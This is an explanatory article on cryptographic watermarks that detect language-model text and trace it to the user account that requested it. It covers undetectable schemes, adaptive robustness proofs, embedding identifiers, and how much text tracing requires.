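# Cryptographic watermarks that trace language-model text to its users

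## How a watermark can mark text without changing it

A language-model watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model produces. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with a secret key can run a test that finds the pattern. The model's operator adds the pattern during generation, so the test works even if machine prose looks exactly like human prose. Ordinary AI detectors look for differences in style instead. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that such detectors become more fragile as models improve, and that false accusations against students had already made the news.

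Most watermarks can show only whether a model produced a text. Cryptographers call these zero-bit watermarks, because the mark carries no further information. In May 2024 Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach, then at the University of Chicago, posted *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users*, which shows how to turn such a mark into one that identifies the account behind the text. They soon retitled the paper *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025. The paper is theoretical, and a University of Chicago news article reports that the three have not implemented their construction. The construction requires a zero-bit watermark, and they prove that the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir meets its requirements.

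### Replacing chance with a key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. The model's computation is deterministic, so answers to the same prompt differ only because of the random draws, and the software can hide a watermark in those draws.

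*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a red/green watermark. The software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list, then raises the probability of every green token. A detector counts the green tokens. This works on passages as short as 25 tokens, but it changes which words the model tends to use, so a user can in principle notice the change or get worse text as a result.

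Christ and colleagues keep the model's probabilities and replace only the source of randomness. They first turn each choice of token into a series of yes-or-no choices, each like the toss of a biased coin. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so a string of about 17 bits can represent each one. The probability that the first bit is 1 is the total probability of all tokens whose strings begin with 1. The same rule gives the probability of each later bit, given the bits already drawn.

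Suppose the next bit should be 1 with probability p. A computer would normally pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and output 1 if u ≤ p. The watermarked model uses the same rule but computes u from the secret key. To someone without the key, u is effectively random, and the chance of a 1 is still exactly p. Someone with the key knows u for each bit and can check whether the 1s appear where u was small and the 0s where u was large.

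The detector makes this check by giving each bit a score, which is ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) if it is 0. In text unrelated to the key, the average score is 1 per bit, whatever the text is. In watermarked text, the average is 1 + ln 2 · H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the toss in bits, a measure of how uncertain its outcome was. A fair toss therefore scores 1.69 on average, while a toss that was 99 percent certain scores 1.06, only slightly above the average for unmarked text. The detector can compute the score without p. This matters because computing p would require the prompt, which someone who finds a suspicious essay or email does not have.

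### Taking the seed from the text itself

If the key were just a long list of random numbers, it could be used only once. With a reused list, a user who repeated a prompt would get the same answer word for word, because the same numbers would decide the same tosses. Christ and colleagues therefore generate the numbers with a pseudorandom function F, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random numbers without the key. For bit number j, the model computes u = F(r, j), where r is a label that must be new for every response.

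The detector has to recover the label r. If r were a counter, the operator would have to keep track of it across all users, and the detector would have to try every value it had ever taken. A random r would have to be included with the text, where it would be visible. The scheme instead uses the opening of the response as r, once that opening is unpredictable enough to be unique.

Empirical entropy measures how unpredictable a piece of text is. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would produce that text. An example in Christ and colleagues' slides lists thirteen successive tokens with probabilities of 1 (six times), then 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The six certain tokens add no entropy. The probabilities of the other seven multiply to about one in a thousand, which gives about 10 bits of empirical entropy.

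Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model draws its first bits with ordinary randomness and keeps a running total of their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, the bits so far become the seed r. The number λ, the security parameter, sets how small the probability of failure must be.
3. From there on, the model computes u = F(r, j) for each bit and outputs 1 if u ≤ p.

The detector has no record of where the seed ended, so it tries every possible opening of the text as r, recomputes the values of u and adds up the scores of the remaining bits. The scores average about 1 per bit for a wrong opening and more for the right one.

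The method depends on seeds not repeating. Christ and colleagues prove that the chance of a new seed matching one of the t − 1 earlier ones is at most (t − 1) · 2^−λ, even if a user sends the same prompt each time. Their slides illustrate the method with an essay that has a 40-bit seed, which would be too short for a busy service because the bound, summed over a million responses, is about 0.45. With λ = 128, the sum is around 10^−27.

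Detecting this version of the watermark requires the whole response, because the seed is at the start. A second version also works on excerpts. It divides the output into blocks, each with enough entropy to carry one mark, and uses each block as the seed for the next, so only the first block is unmarked. An excerpt that contains two complete consecutive blocks is enough for detection, but the detector has to search for where the seed block starts and ends and where the marked text after it ends.

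### Four properties

Soundness means that the detector almost never flags text produced independently of the key. For any fixed text, the probability that a randomly chosen key raises a false alarm must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. Here the detector raises an alarm when n bits score more than n + λ√n in total. Unmarked text scores n on average with a standard deviation of √n, so this threshold is λ standard deviations above the average. For a text of L bits, the proved bound on the probability of a false alarm is L · (4/5)^λ. With λ = 128 and 10,000 bits, or nearly 600 tokens, the bound is about four in a billion.

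A watermarking scheme is undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can do more than negligibly better than guessing whether a system is the original model or the watermarked one. The observer may send the system any prompts, choosing each in light of earlier answers, and may consult the original model for comparison. An undetectable watermark also causes no loss of quality that a practical test could find, because such a test would tell the two systems apart. The definition covers only efficient observers because one with unlimited computing power could try every possible key.

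Completeness guarantees that the detector will find the mark in unedited output with enough empirical entropy. For a response of L bits, Christ and colleagues prove it when the entropy is at least (4/ln 2) · λ√L. Entropy in natural language grows roughly in proportion to length, a pattern that Christ and colleagues also measured in the output of popular models, so a long enough text will qualify. With λ = 128, the formula requires some 32,000 tokens even if every bit is a fair coin toss, which is far more random than any real prose. The proof is conservative, and the average score of such text would pass the detection threshold after about 2,000 tokens. Much of that length is needed because the threshold is high. The red/green detector uses a lower threshold of four standard deviations and accepts about three false alarms in 100,000.

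The paper also gives a simpler scheme in which the required entropy does not grow with the length of the text. The model redraws its whole response until a keyed function of the text outputs b zeros. This takes about 2^b attempts, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires about a million attempts for each marked answer. When the paper was published, it was still an open problem whether one scheme could combine the low entropy requirement with negligible false alarms.

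Robustness goes beyond completeness and requires the mark to survive editing. The scheme guarantees only that a sufficiently long unbroken excerpt will still test positive. A user can ask for an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis, which leaves no unbroken stretch of the original output. Replacing enough words with synonyms can have the same effect. No undetectable scheme can prevent another attack, which works if the service lets users specify how a response begins. The user requests one token at a time, each time supplying the text so far. Because the mark must be undetectable, each token has to follow the original model's probabilities, so the assembled text is statistically the same as unmarked text. The attack takes one query per token. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach also require the mark to survive when a user prompts many times and edits the results together.

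### Text that cannot carry a mark

A watermark that is both undetectable and sound must leave some responses unmarked. For example, a competent model asked for the Gettysburg Address will return Lincoln's speech with a probability close to 1, so the response has almost no empirical entropy. If a watermark changed the words, anyone who knows the speech could see the change, and the scheme would not be undetectable. If it marked the speech without changing the words, the detector would flag a text that Lincoln wrote in 1863, so the scheme would not be sound.

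Christ and colleagues prove a general form of this. If a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of outputs with empirical entropy of at most t bits, an observer can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. There are at most 2^t such outputs, and each appears often enough for the observer to measure its frequency and compare it with its frequency under the original model. The attack is therefore practical only when t is small.

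Entropy has to be measured for the particular response, not averaged over all the model's responses. Suppose a model returns an empty answer 99 percent of the time and 100,000 random bits otherwise. Its average entropy is over 1,000 bits, yet 99 of every 100 answers are empty and cannot carry a mark. A watermark of this kind will therefore miss recitations, stock phrases and short factual answers, however well it is engineered.

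### Why detection is not enough

Suppose a scammer uses a commercial model to write messages to victims. A zero-bit watermark can show that the messages came from the model, but not which account requested them, so the scammer can keep using the account to write more. If the operator could trace a message to the account, it could cut off access, and investigators would have a lead. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach set out to make this tracing possible.

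An obvious way to trace text to users is to give each one a separate key, but this makes detection slow. Generation is no harder than before, because the model uses the key of whoever is logged in, but the detector must try every key on a text of unknown origin. A service with 100 million accounts would have to run up to 100 million tests on a single text. Even checking whether the model wrote the text at all would require the full search.

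The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of keys checked. For a 10,000-bit text, the bound on that risk is four in a billion for one key but about 0.4 for 100 million keys, which is too high to be reassuring. Raising λ by about 83 would restore the original bound, but a larger λ requires more text for every detection. The search time seems the worse problem, because no choice of λ reduces it.

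Cohen and colleagues wanted a multi-user watermark with two procedures. One would detect short excerpts as well as the underlying zero-bit scheme does, and the other would trace longer excerpts to an account, or to members of a group who pooled their outputs. They put the user's identity into the text as a message, so that the detector can read it without trying different users' keys. They also wanted the method to work with any suitable zero-bit scheme, used as a sealed component, so that later improvements to the component would carry over. In more recent work on such components, Wang and Shang (2025) tested a practical watermark on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, but their formal guarantee of undetectability applies only to a separate, theoretical construction.

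## Keeping the mark detectable when users prompt repeatedly

People often ask a model for several versions of a text, change their instructions along the way and paste the best parts together. Before the work of Cohen and colleagues, published proofs of robustness covered only one answer to one prompt, so they did not guarantee that text assembled this way would still carry a detectable mark.

### From one prompt to many

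Cryptographers state the guarantee that a mark stays detectable as an experiment in which an adversary, which can be any efficient algorithm, tries to make the scheme fail. The one-prompt experiment starts with a fixed prompt. The operator then draws a secret key and generates one marked answer, which the adversary may edit. The adversary wins if the edited text still contains enough of the model's output but the detector misses the mark.

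The definition must specify what counts as "enough of the model's output", because an adversary could otherwise win by discarding the answer and returning unrelated text. It does so with a robustness condition R, a formula that takes the prompts, the answers and the final text and returns yes or no. If R returns no, the definition does not guarantee detection, although the detector may still find the mark.

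Cohen and colleagues' adaptive experiment goes as follows:

1. The operator draws a key and keeps it secret.
2. The adversary sends prompts to the watermarked model, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers.
3. The adversary outputs a single text, which may combine and edit any of the answers.
4. The adversary wins if R, applied to all the prompts and answers, returns yes and the detector finds no mark.

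A scheme is adaptively robust if every efficient adversary has a negligible chance of winning. The adversary never sees the key and cannot run the detector.

The adaptive guarantee is stronger because it also covers prompts that depend on the key. A prompt fixed before the operator draws the key cannot depend on it. But each answer the adversary receives does depend on the key, and the adversary can put that text in the next prompt. Chat services do this routinely, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers.

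### A model that stops marking

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, two of the three designers of the undetectable scheme, found an example showing that robustness against a single prompt doesn't guarantee robustness against repeated prompts. They start with any sound scheme that is robust in the one-prompt experiment and change it so that the software first runs the detector on each prompt. The model then watermarks its answers to unmarked prompts, while marked prompts get unwatermarked answers from the original model.

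The altered scheme still passes the one-prompt test. By soundness, the detector almost never flags a prompt chosen before the key is generated, so the model almost always marks its answer. In the adaptive experiment, the adversary asks for any text and sends the answer back as a prompt. The detector flags that prompt, so the model's reply is unmarked. This attack takes two prompts and no editing, and it can work even if the scheme is undetectable, because a user without the key cannot tell that the marking has stopped.

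Nobody would want to deploy such a scheme, but its existence shows that one-prompt robustness does not always imply adaptive robustness. An earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper claimed that it does for certain zero-bit schemes. Christ and Gunn pointed out the error, and the corrected paper instead proves adaptive robustness for one scheme, designed by Christ and colleagues.

### Blocks and the condition R_k

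Cohen and colleagues divide each answer into blocks so that they can state R in a form that suits many schemes. A block is a stretch of output unpredictable enough to carry one zero-bit mark. Each scheme has its own test for whether a stretch qualifies, which may depend on the model and on λ but not on the key. The first block ends as soon as the text so far passes the test, and the next one starts there. Leftover text at the end does not count. The test also depends on the prompt and the preceding text, since words that are surprising in one context may be nearly certain in another.

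Each scheme's rule for when a passage approximates a block may require an exact copy or allow some changes. The condition R_k holds if a text contains passages that approximate at least k different blocks, counted across all the answers the user has received. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of guarantee AEB-robustness, for "approximates enough blocks".

Suppose blocks are about a paragraph long. A user asks for a report and receives blocks A1, A2 and A3, then asks again and receives B1 and B2. The user's final text consists of A3, a new paragraph, B1, and A1 with four words replaced. If only exact copies count, the text contains two generated blocks, so R_1 and R_2 hold but R_3 does not. If the rule allows a few replaced words, R_3 holds too. The order of the blocks doesn't matter, and pasting A3 twice would not raise the count.

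Earlier papers measured unpredictability in different ways and allowed different edits, so a theorem about one scheme did not carry over to another. Cohen and colleagues show that several of these schemes fit the new description. In one, whose mark anyone can detect with a public key, every passage of a certain length is a block and only exact copies count. In another, which fits after a small change to its detector, a block is a passage in which the model was uncertain enough about its tokens, and a copy still counts if a limited share of those tokens is replaced. They prove robustness for these schemes only in the one-prompt experiment.

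The red/green watermark does not fit this approach. Cohen and colleagues examine a simplified version with one fixed green list, in which a common word such as "the" can raise the count of green tokens by itself. The detection threshold must rise with the frequency of the most common token to prevent false alarms, but it must also stay below a certain limit to avoid missing marked text. The proved bounds conflict once a single token makes up more than 1/(64λ) of the text, or 0.08 percent when λ is 20. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts, "the" accounts for about 7 percent of the words.

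With this common language, Cohen and colleagues need only one proof for their tracing method. They show that embedding identifiers with any undetectable, sound and adaptively R_1-robust zero-bit scheme gives a scheme that is R_k-robust for some larger k, with the same blocks and approximation rule. The zero-bit scheme must be adaptively robust even if each user sends only one prompt, because the method writes an answer in pieces and includes the marked text so far in the prompt for each new piece.

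### Reducing many prompts to one

In the scheme of Christ and colleagues, a passage is a block if it has enough empirical entropy for its length, and a text approximates a block only by copying it exactly. Their 2023 proof already implies R_1-robustness for a single prompt, meaning that the detector will almost certainly find the mark in any text that contains an exact copy of one block. Cohen and colleagues extend this to many prompts by showing that an adversary who gets such a text past the detector using many prompts could be turned into one who does so using a single prompt.

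The proof first replaces the keyed function that decides the model's choices with a truly random one, a change that no efficient adversary can notice. A random function's values at different inputs are independent, so two answers that share no inputs are as independent as if each had its own key.

Two answers are very unlikely to share an input, because every input includes a seed and seeds almost never repeat. Christ and Gunn's counterexample does reuse inputs, because when it runs the detector on a marked prompt, it evaluates the function at inputs it used to write the earlier answer.

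Now suppose an adversary sends q prompts and wins with probability f. A one-prompt adversary can use it as follows:

1. Choose one of the q prompts at random and send it to the real watermarked model.
2. Answer the other q − 1 prompts with a simulated copy of the model that uses a separate random function.
3. Output whatever text the original adversary produces.

The original adversary cannot detect the substitution unless an input repeats. If it wins, which happens with probability f, its text contains a block from at least one answer, and with probability at least 1/q that answer came from the real model. In that case, the one-prompt adversary wins too, because the text contains a real block and the detector misses it. Apart from the negligible chance of a repeated input, the one-prompt adversary wins with probability at least f/q. The 2023 proof shows that this probability is negligible,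 so f must be negligible too. The resulting bound is weaker by a factor of q, the number of prompts, so for a million prompts it is a million times weaker.

### How long a block is

To count as a block, a passage of ℓ bits must have empirical entropy of at least (8/ln 2) · λ√ℓ. These blocks are longer than the scheme's internal seed blocks. The factor of 8 allows for a passage that starts partway through one seed block and must still contain all of the next two.

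The formula gives entropy in bits. If each bit of output carries h bits of entropy on average, the condition becomes ℓ ≥ (8λ/(h · ln 2))². With λ = 20 and h = 0.2, a block needs about 1.33 million bits. At 17 bits per token, that is about 78,400 tokens, the length of a short novel. The block must come from a single answer, and the user must copy it unchanged.

This number is a sufficient condition calculated from a proof, so the actual minimum may be lower. With the same λ and h, the average score would pass the detection threshold about 6,100 tokens into an answer. The first 4,900 or so would be the unmarked seed block, and the remaining 1,200 would carry enough of the mark to reach the threshold.

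The chosen values of h and λ are also generous. An h of 0.2 is 3.4 bits per token, but *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy of typical language models at around one bit per word. At one bit per token, the formula gives about 900,000 tokens.

The soundness proof also gives no useful guarantee at λ = 20. For the version of the scheme that works on excerpts, the bound on the probability of a false alarm in a text of L bits is L³ · (4/5)^λ, which is far above 1 here. Bringing it below one in a million for a text one block long would require a λ of about 330. A block would then need about 21 million tokens, even with h = 0.2.

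### Codes that tolerate edits

Christ and Gunn later designed a watermark that does not require exact copying, using what they call a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. A pseudorandom code does this too, but its codewords look like random coin tosses to anyone without the key.

The software can therefore use a codeword in place of the random numbers that decide the model's choices. The text becomes a noisy copy of the codeword. Its bits tend to match the codeword where the model was uncertain, but carry little information about it where the model was nearly certain. Edits add more noise, and the mark stays detectable as long as the total noise is within the code's limits.

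The redundancy lies in a secret list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions in the codeword whose bits should add up to an even number. In a random string, about half the checks hold. If someone flips a share δ of the bits in a codeword, a check on t positions holds with probability about (1 + (1 − 2δ)^t)/2. With a tenth of the bits flipped and ten positions per check, that probability is 55 percent, which a decoder with several thousand checks can reliably distinguish from the 50 percent expected in a random string.

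Christ and Gunn proved that this works if the errors do not depend on the key or on earlier codewords. Cohen and colleagues conjectured that the resulting watermark is also adaptively robust. Alrabiah and colleagues proved that the code is adaptively robust after a slight modification, in which the encoder adds a fixed number of random errors instead of flipping each bit independently.

The proof depends on keeping the decoder's checks secret, because an adversary who knew them could defeat them with few changes. The number of possible checks that fit the code grows faster than any polynomial in the codeword's length, and even to someone with the encoding key, the decoder's list looks like a random sample of them. Alrabiah and colleagues show that noticeably more than half of all the possible checks still hold, whichever bits the adversary flips within the allowed share. The same is then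 almost certainly true of the decoder's sample.

The zero-bit code can tolerate any fixed share of substitutions below one half. No code can do better, because flipping half the bits can turn a codeword into noise. A code that carries a one-bit message can tolerate any fixed share below one quarter, which is also the best possible. A codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1 agree in about half their positions, so an adversary can build a string that differs from each in only about a quarter of them.

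These limits apply to bits of the codeword, so replacing nearly half the words in an essay might still remove the mark. Predictable text matches the codeword poorly, which uses up many of the allowed errors before anyone edits it. The adaptive proof covers only substitutions, but people editing prose also add and delete words. Earlier codes could handle some insertions and deletions, but only if the edits did not depend on codewords the editor had already seen.

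The code also needs a stronger cryptographic assumption than the 2023 scheme, which needs only a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The code assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that it is hard to solve a system of equations in 0s and 1s when some of the given answers are wrong.

Alrabiah and colleagues also consider adversaries who can run the detector, as they could if an operator made it public. They could submit slightly different texts and learn about the key from which ones pass. To prevent this, Alrabiah and colleagues use a decoder that reconstructs the original codeword and rejects any string too far from it. The result then depends only on a distance that the adversary could calculate without the key.

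### Excerpts that straddle two blocks

Even for exact copies, R_1 excludes some text that the 2023 theorem of Christ and colleagues covers. If a user copies the second half of one block and the first half of the next, the passage may be as long and as unpredictable as a block, and the theorem then guarantees detection. But R_1 does not hold, because the passage contains no complete block. If all blocks were equally long, an excerpt would have to be almost two blocks long to always contain a complete one.

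Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, object to this restriction, which comes from dividing each answer into blocks that cannot overlap. They propose a more general rule, called an attribution map, that lists the passages of an answer that count as traceable to the model and allows them to overlap. Each new token may add passages that end with it but may not remove any already listed.

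The definition also uses a ledger, a complete record of prompts and answers. A text is attributable if it matches a listed passage from any answer in the ledger, or comes close enough by a chosen measure. The ledger only defines which results are correct, and a good watermark should give the same results without storing anyone's conversations. A scheme is adaptively robust if no efficient adversary can produce an attributable text that the detector misses.

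The adaptive proof for the 2023 scheme needs only one sufficient passage from one answer, so it does not depend on dividing answers into separate blocks. The division matters more for the tracing method, which marks each block separately and whose guarantee depends on how many different blocks a text contains.

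## Embedding a user's identifier in the text

A zero-bit detector tests whether a text was watermarked with a given key. Cohen and colleagues give the operator many keys and encode a number by varying which of them the model uses. If that number is an account's identifier, the operator can recover it from a text and find the account.

### Two keys for every bit

To embed an identifier of L bits, the operator generates 2L independent zero-bit keys, two for each position in the identifier. One key stands for a 0 at that position and the other for a 1. All accounts share this set of keys, and the bits of each identifier determine which key the operator uses from each pair.

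The model then writes every answer one block at a time:

1. The software picks one of the L positions at random.
2. It looks up the user's bit at that position and takes the key for that bit.
3. It runs the zero-bit watermarked model with this key on the prompt and the text so far, and keeps the first complete block.
4. It repeats these steps until the model finishes before completing another block, and then adds the leftover text.

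To read the identifier, the operator runs the zero-bit detector on the text with all 2L keys. If the detector finds the mark of a position's 0 key, the operator reads a 0. If it finds only the mark of the 1 key, the operator reads a 1. If it finds neither, the operator records the bit as unknown (an erasure).

Suppose a service has 16 accounts, so that identifiers have 4 bits and the operator holds eight keys. A user with the identifier 1011 receives an answer of six blocks, for which the software happened to pick positions 3, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The user deletes the fifth block and publishes the rest. The eight tests then give these results:

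| Position | Key for 0 | Key for 1 | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no mark | mark in blocks 2 and 6 | 1 |
| 2 | no mark | no mark | unknown |
| 3 | no mark | mark in blocks 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 | no mark | mark in block 4 | 1 |

The deleted block was the only one that carried position 2. The operator reads 1?11, which fits accounts 1011 and 1111, leaving two suspects out of 16. An erasure is likely with so little text, because five random blocks cover all four positions only 23 percent of the time.

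The software picks positions at random because, if every answer went through them in order, a user could combine just the first blocks of many answers into a text of any length that revealed only one bit.

The work needed for detection now grows with the length of the identifier, not the number of accounts. A 28-bit identifier can distinguish 2^28 accounts, or about 268 million, and the operator runs the detector only 56 times. The bound on the false-alarm risk also rises only 56-fold. For a 10,000-bit text and λ = 128, it rises from about four in a billion for one key to about two in ten million for all 56.

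The longer watermark is also as hard to notice as the zero-bit one. To someone without the keys, each block looks like the original model's continuation of the text so far, and a chain of such continuations has the same distribution as one uninterrupted answer. This requires a model that can continue from any opening, as ordinary transformer models can.

### Why the operator reads the right bits

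Cohen and colleagues prove that if a text approximates at least k blocks of a user's output, the operator will almost certainly read no bits incorrectly and find at most a fraction δ of them unreadable. The proof changes the experiment in three steps, none of which noticeably lowers the user's chance of defeating the scheme, until only a counting problem remains.

The first step uses soundness. When the model writes for one user, it never uses the L keys that stand for the opposite bits of that user's identifier. The user's text is therefore independent of those keys, whatever prompts the user chose, and the detector will almost certainly find no mark with any of them. As a result, the detector may fail to recover a bit, but it will almost never recover a wrong one.

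The second step uses adaptive robustness. For each of the L keys that the model did use, the proof replaces the detector with a direct check of whether the text approximates a block written with that key. Whenever the check succeeds, the detector almost certainly succeeds too, because otherwise an attacker could defeat that one key by following the user's strategy and simulating all the other keys. The detector may find marks in passages that fail the check, but this can only reduce the number of erasures.

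The third step uses undetectability to replace the watermarked model with the original one. The software still picks a position for every block, but the text no longer depends on the choice. The positions of whichever blocks the user keeps are therefore random and independent. No efficient user can tell this experiment from the real one, so the same conclusion holds there, apart from a negligible error.

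The remaining question is how many positions k random blocks leave uncovered. Mathematicians know it as the problem of throwing k balls into L bins and counting the empty ones. All k blocks miss a given position with probability (1 − 1/L)^k, which is at most e^(−k/L). The chance that they miss at least one of the L positions is then at most L · e^(−k/L). This falls to e^(−λ) when the number of blocks reaches

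k* = L(ln L + λ).

The formula does not depend on how much text the user has seen. Even if a user generates a million blocks and chooses freely among them, any k* of those blocks will almost certainly reveal the whole identifier.

### The cost for 268 million accounts

With L = 28 and λ = 20, the formula gives 28 × (3.33 + 20), or 654 blocks after rounding up. The chance that these leave a position uncovered is at most two in a billion. Most of the blocks are needed only to make failure this rare, since random blocks cover all 28 positions after about 110 on average, and 223 limit the chance of a gap to 1 percent. A text with only 28 blocks would leave about ten of the 28 bits unknown, which narrows 268 million accounts to about a thousand.

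The total length also depends on the underlying zero-bit scheme. With the scheme of Christ and colleagues, blocks of about 78,400 tokens are sufficient at λ = 20 if each bit of output carries 0.2 bits of entropy, so 654 blocks come to about 51 million tokens, or several hundred novels. At the more realistic rate of one bit of entropy per token, the total is about 590 million. Nobody has measured how much text the construction would need in practice. But these calculated totals are far longer than an email or an essay, so the proof does not guarantee that the construction works on ordinary texts.

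A better zero-bit scheme would shorten the blocks, but tracing would still require many of them. If a future scheme could mark every 100 tokens, tracing would take 654 blocks, or 65,400 tokens, by this formula. Any method that puts each bit in a separate block needs at least 28 blocks to recover 28 bits, so spreading the bits more efficiently among blocks could shorten the text by a factor of at most 23.

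Cohen and colleagues also give a formula for readings with erasures:

k* = L · ln(1 / (δ − √((λ + ln 2)/(2L)))).

After k blocks, the share of uncovered positions is about e^(−k/L). The square root is a safety margin for random variation around that share, and the formula applies only if δ is larger than the margin. The theorem uses whichever of the two formulas is smaller. The operator does not have to choose δ in advance, because the construction is the same for every δ.

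The second formula does not help with a 28-bit identifier. The margin is 0.61 at λ = 20, so the operator would have to accept losing more than 17 bits, and each lost bit doubles the number of suspects. For long messages, accepting some loss greatly reduces the number of blocks needed. With L = 10,000, recovering at least half the bits takes about 7,600 blocks, compared with about 292,000 to recover all of them. No service needs account numbers that long, but the codes that trace colluding users are long and can tolerate erasures. Cohen and colleagues also suggest, but do not work out, a variant that stores the identifier in an error-correcting code so that the operator could recover all of it from an incomplete reading.

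### If users could tell the keys apart

The third step of the proof fails for a watermark that users can notice. A user who can recognise which blocks came from the same key could generate text until they had thousands of blocks from one key, then publish only those. The operator would see clearly that the model wrote the text, but would learn only one bit of the identifier.

For such watermarks, Cohen and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee, which requires the text to contain nearly all the blocks the user received. Suppose a user with a 28-bit identifier has received 10,000 blocks. About 357 blocks carry each bit of the identifier, so the user can erase a bit by leaving out those blocks, which make up less than 4 percent of the text. To be sure of every bit, the operator needs all 10,000 blocks. The guarantee still holds if the user reorders the blocks, adds other text and makes edits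 that the zero-bit scheme allows. It also assumes a zero-bit scheme that is adaptively robust but not undetectable, and Cohen and colleagues know of no such scheme.

They suggest a remedy but have not proved that it works. The operator could generate many interchangeable keys for each bit and have the software pick one at random for every block, so that users would rarely see the same key twice. Detection time would rise in proportion. With 100 keys in place of each original one, the 28-bit example would take 5,600 detector runs instead of 56. Repeats would still occur, because the software would have 2,800 keys to pick from for each user, and the chance of a repeat passes one half after about 62 blocks.

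Cohen and colleagues nevertheless suspect that full undetectability is not necessary in practice. Their proof allows for a user who can sort blocks perfectly by key, whereas users of existing detectable schemes would get only partial clues. To prove that less is enough, they would need a limit on how much those clues reveal, and the known limits for red/green schemes look too weak even for a single answer.

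### One long passage or many scattered blocks

Christ and Gunn had already built an L-bit watermark more directly, using a pseudorandom code that can hold an L-bit message in each codeword. A single passage can therefore carry the whole identifier if it has on the order of L + λ bits of entropy. If Cohen and colleagues' construction uses Christ and Gunn's zero-bit scheme, it needs on the order of Lλ blocks with about λ bits of entropy each, or Lλ² bits in total. For L = 28 and λ = 20, ignoring constant factors, this construction would need 11,200 bits of entropy, compared with 48 for Christ and Gunn's L-bit watermark.

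The newer construction needs more text, but its blocks may come from anywhere in the user's history. Christ and Gunn's guarantee requires one contiguous passage from one answer. If a user takes a short excerpt from each of a thousand answers, no passage may be long enough for that guarantee, but in the newer construction every excerpt that contains a block adds to the count. Christ and Gunn's scheme also requires a key as long as the longest text the model can produce.

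### How little text could be enough

In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (July 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues prove that, in the most favourable conditions, a text must be about (log N)/h tokens long to identify one of N users, where h is the average entropy per token. The result applies to watermarks that leave the model's output distribution exactly as it was.

One scheme gives each user a private list of random numbers that determines every token the model writes for that user. To trace a text, the operator finds which users' lists would have produced exactly those tokens. The operator names a user only if the model's probability of writing the text was below δ/N, where N is the number of users. An innocent user's list produces the text with that same probability, so the risk of naming any particular innocent user is below δ/N. Text is improbable enough once its total entropy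 exceeds log(N/δ). No method can do much better, because naming one of N users requires log N of information, and n tokens with average entropy h carry at most about n · h.

For 2^28 users, log N is 28 bits. If each token carries 3.4 bits of entropy, the same rate used for the figure of 51 million tokens, the law gives a length of about 8 tokens. Limiting the total risk of accusing an innocent user to one in a million raises this to about 14 tokens.

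Much of this gap exists because the two schemes have to withstand different changes to the text. The tracing method of Li and colleagues needs an exact copy, so changing one word defeats it, and they leave the case of edited text open. The operator must also know the model's probabilities for the text, which normally means knowing the prompt, and must check every user's list. The theorem applies to a single text, so it does not cover a user who prompts repeatedly and combines the answers. It is also not strictly a lower limit for the construction of Cohen and colleagues, whose output only has to look unchanged to efficient observers.

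Li and colleagues also measured how detection and tracing differ, using a red/green watermark on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, 62 percent of tokens were green under the right user's key and 25 percent under anyone else's. Detection became reliable at about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Even to name the right user only half the time, the operator needed 16 tokens with 2^8 users and 61 with 2^28, or about 2.3 more tokens for every doubling. A 40-token excerpt from a service with 2^28 accounts would therefore be easy to recognise as machine-written but hard to trace.

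### Practical schemes

Other recent schemes fit identifiers into texts of a few hundred tokens by favouring some tokens over others. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIMPLEMARK* that text cannot carry even one bit if every key must leave each token's distribution unchanged. Undetectable schemes are consistent with this result because, once the key is fixed, their output differs from the original model's, although people without the key cannot detect the difference. *SIMPLEMARK* lets the operator limit how far each token's distribution may move. Its main decoder must rerun the model and score every possible identifier, which would mean 268 million candidates for 28 bits.

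In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) turn a 24-bit identifier into a codeword of 127 or 200 bits and put one bit in each token. As in the red/green watermark, the software splits the vocabulary in two for each token, but here it strongly favours the half that matches the next bit. To read the identifier, the operator recovers a noisy codeword from the text and looks for the nearest entry in a table of all 16.8 million codewords, which takes less than a tenth of a second. In 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B, the method recovered the whole identifier at least 99.8 percent of the time.

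Results were weaker for 127-token texts from models trained to follow instructions, whose next words are more predictable. Janas and colleagues recommend one version because it tolerates inserted and deleted words. It recovered 61.6 percent of identifiers in texts from one of these models. In a separate test with 20-bit identifiers and 200 tokens, inserting random words amounting to 10 percent of the text reduced its success rate to just under 60 percent.

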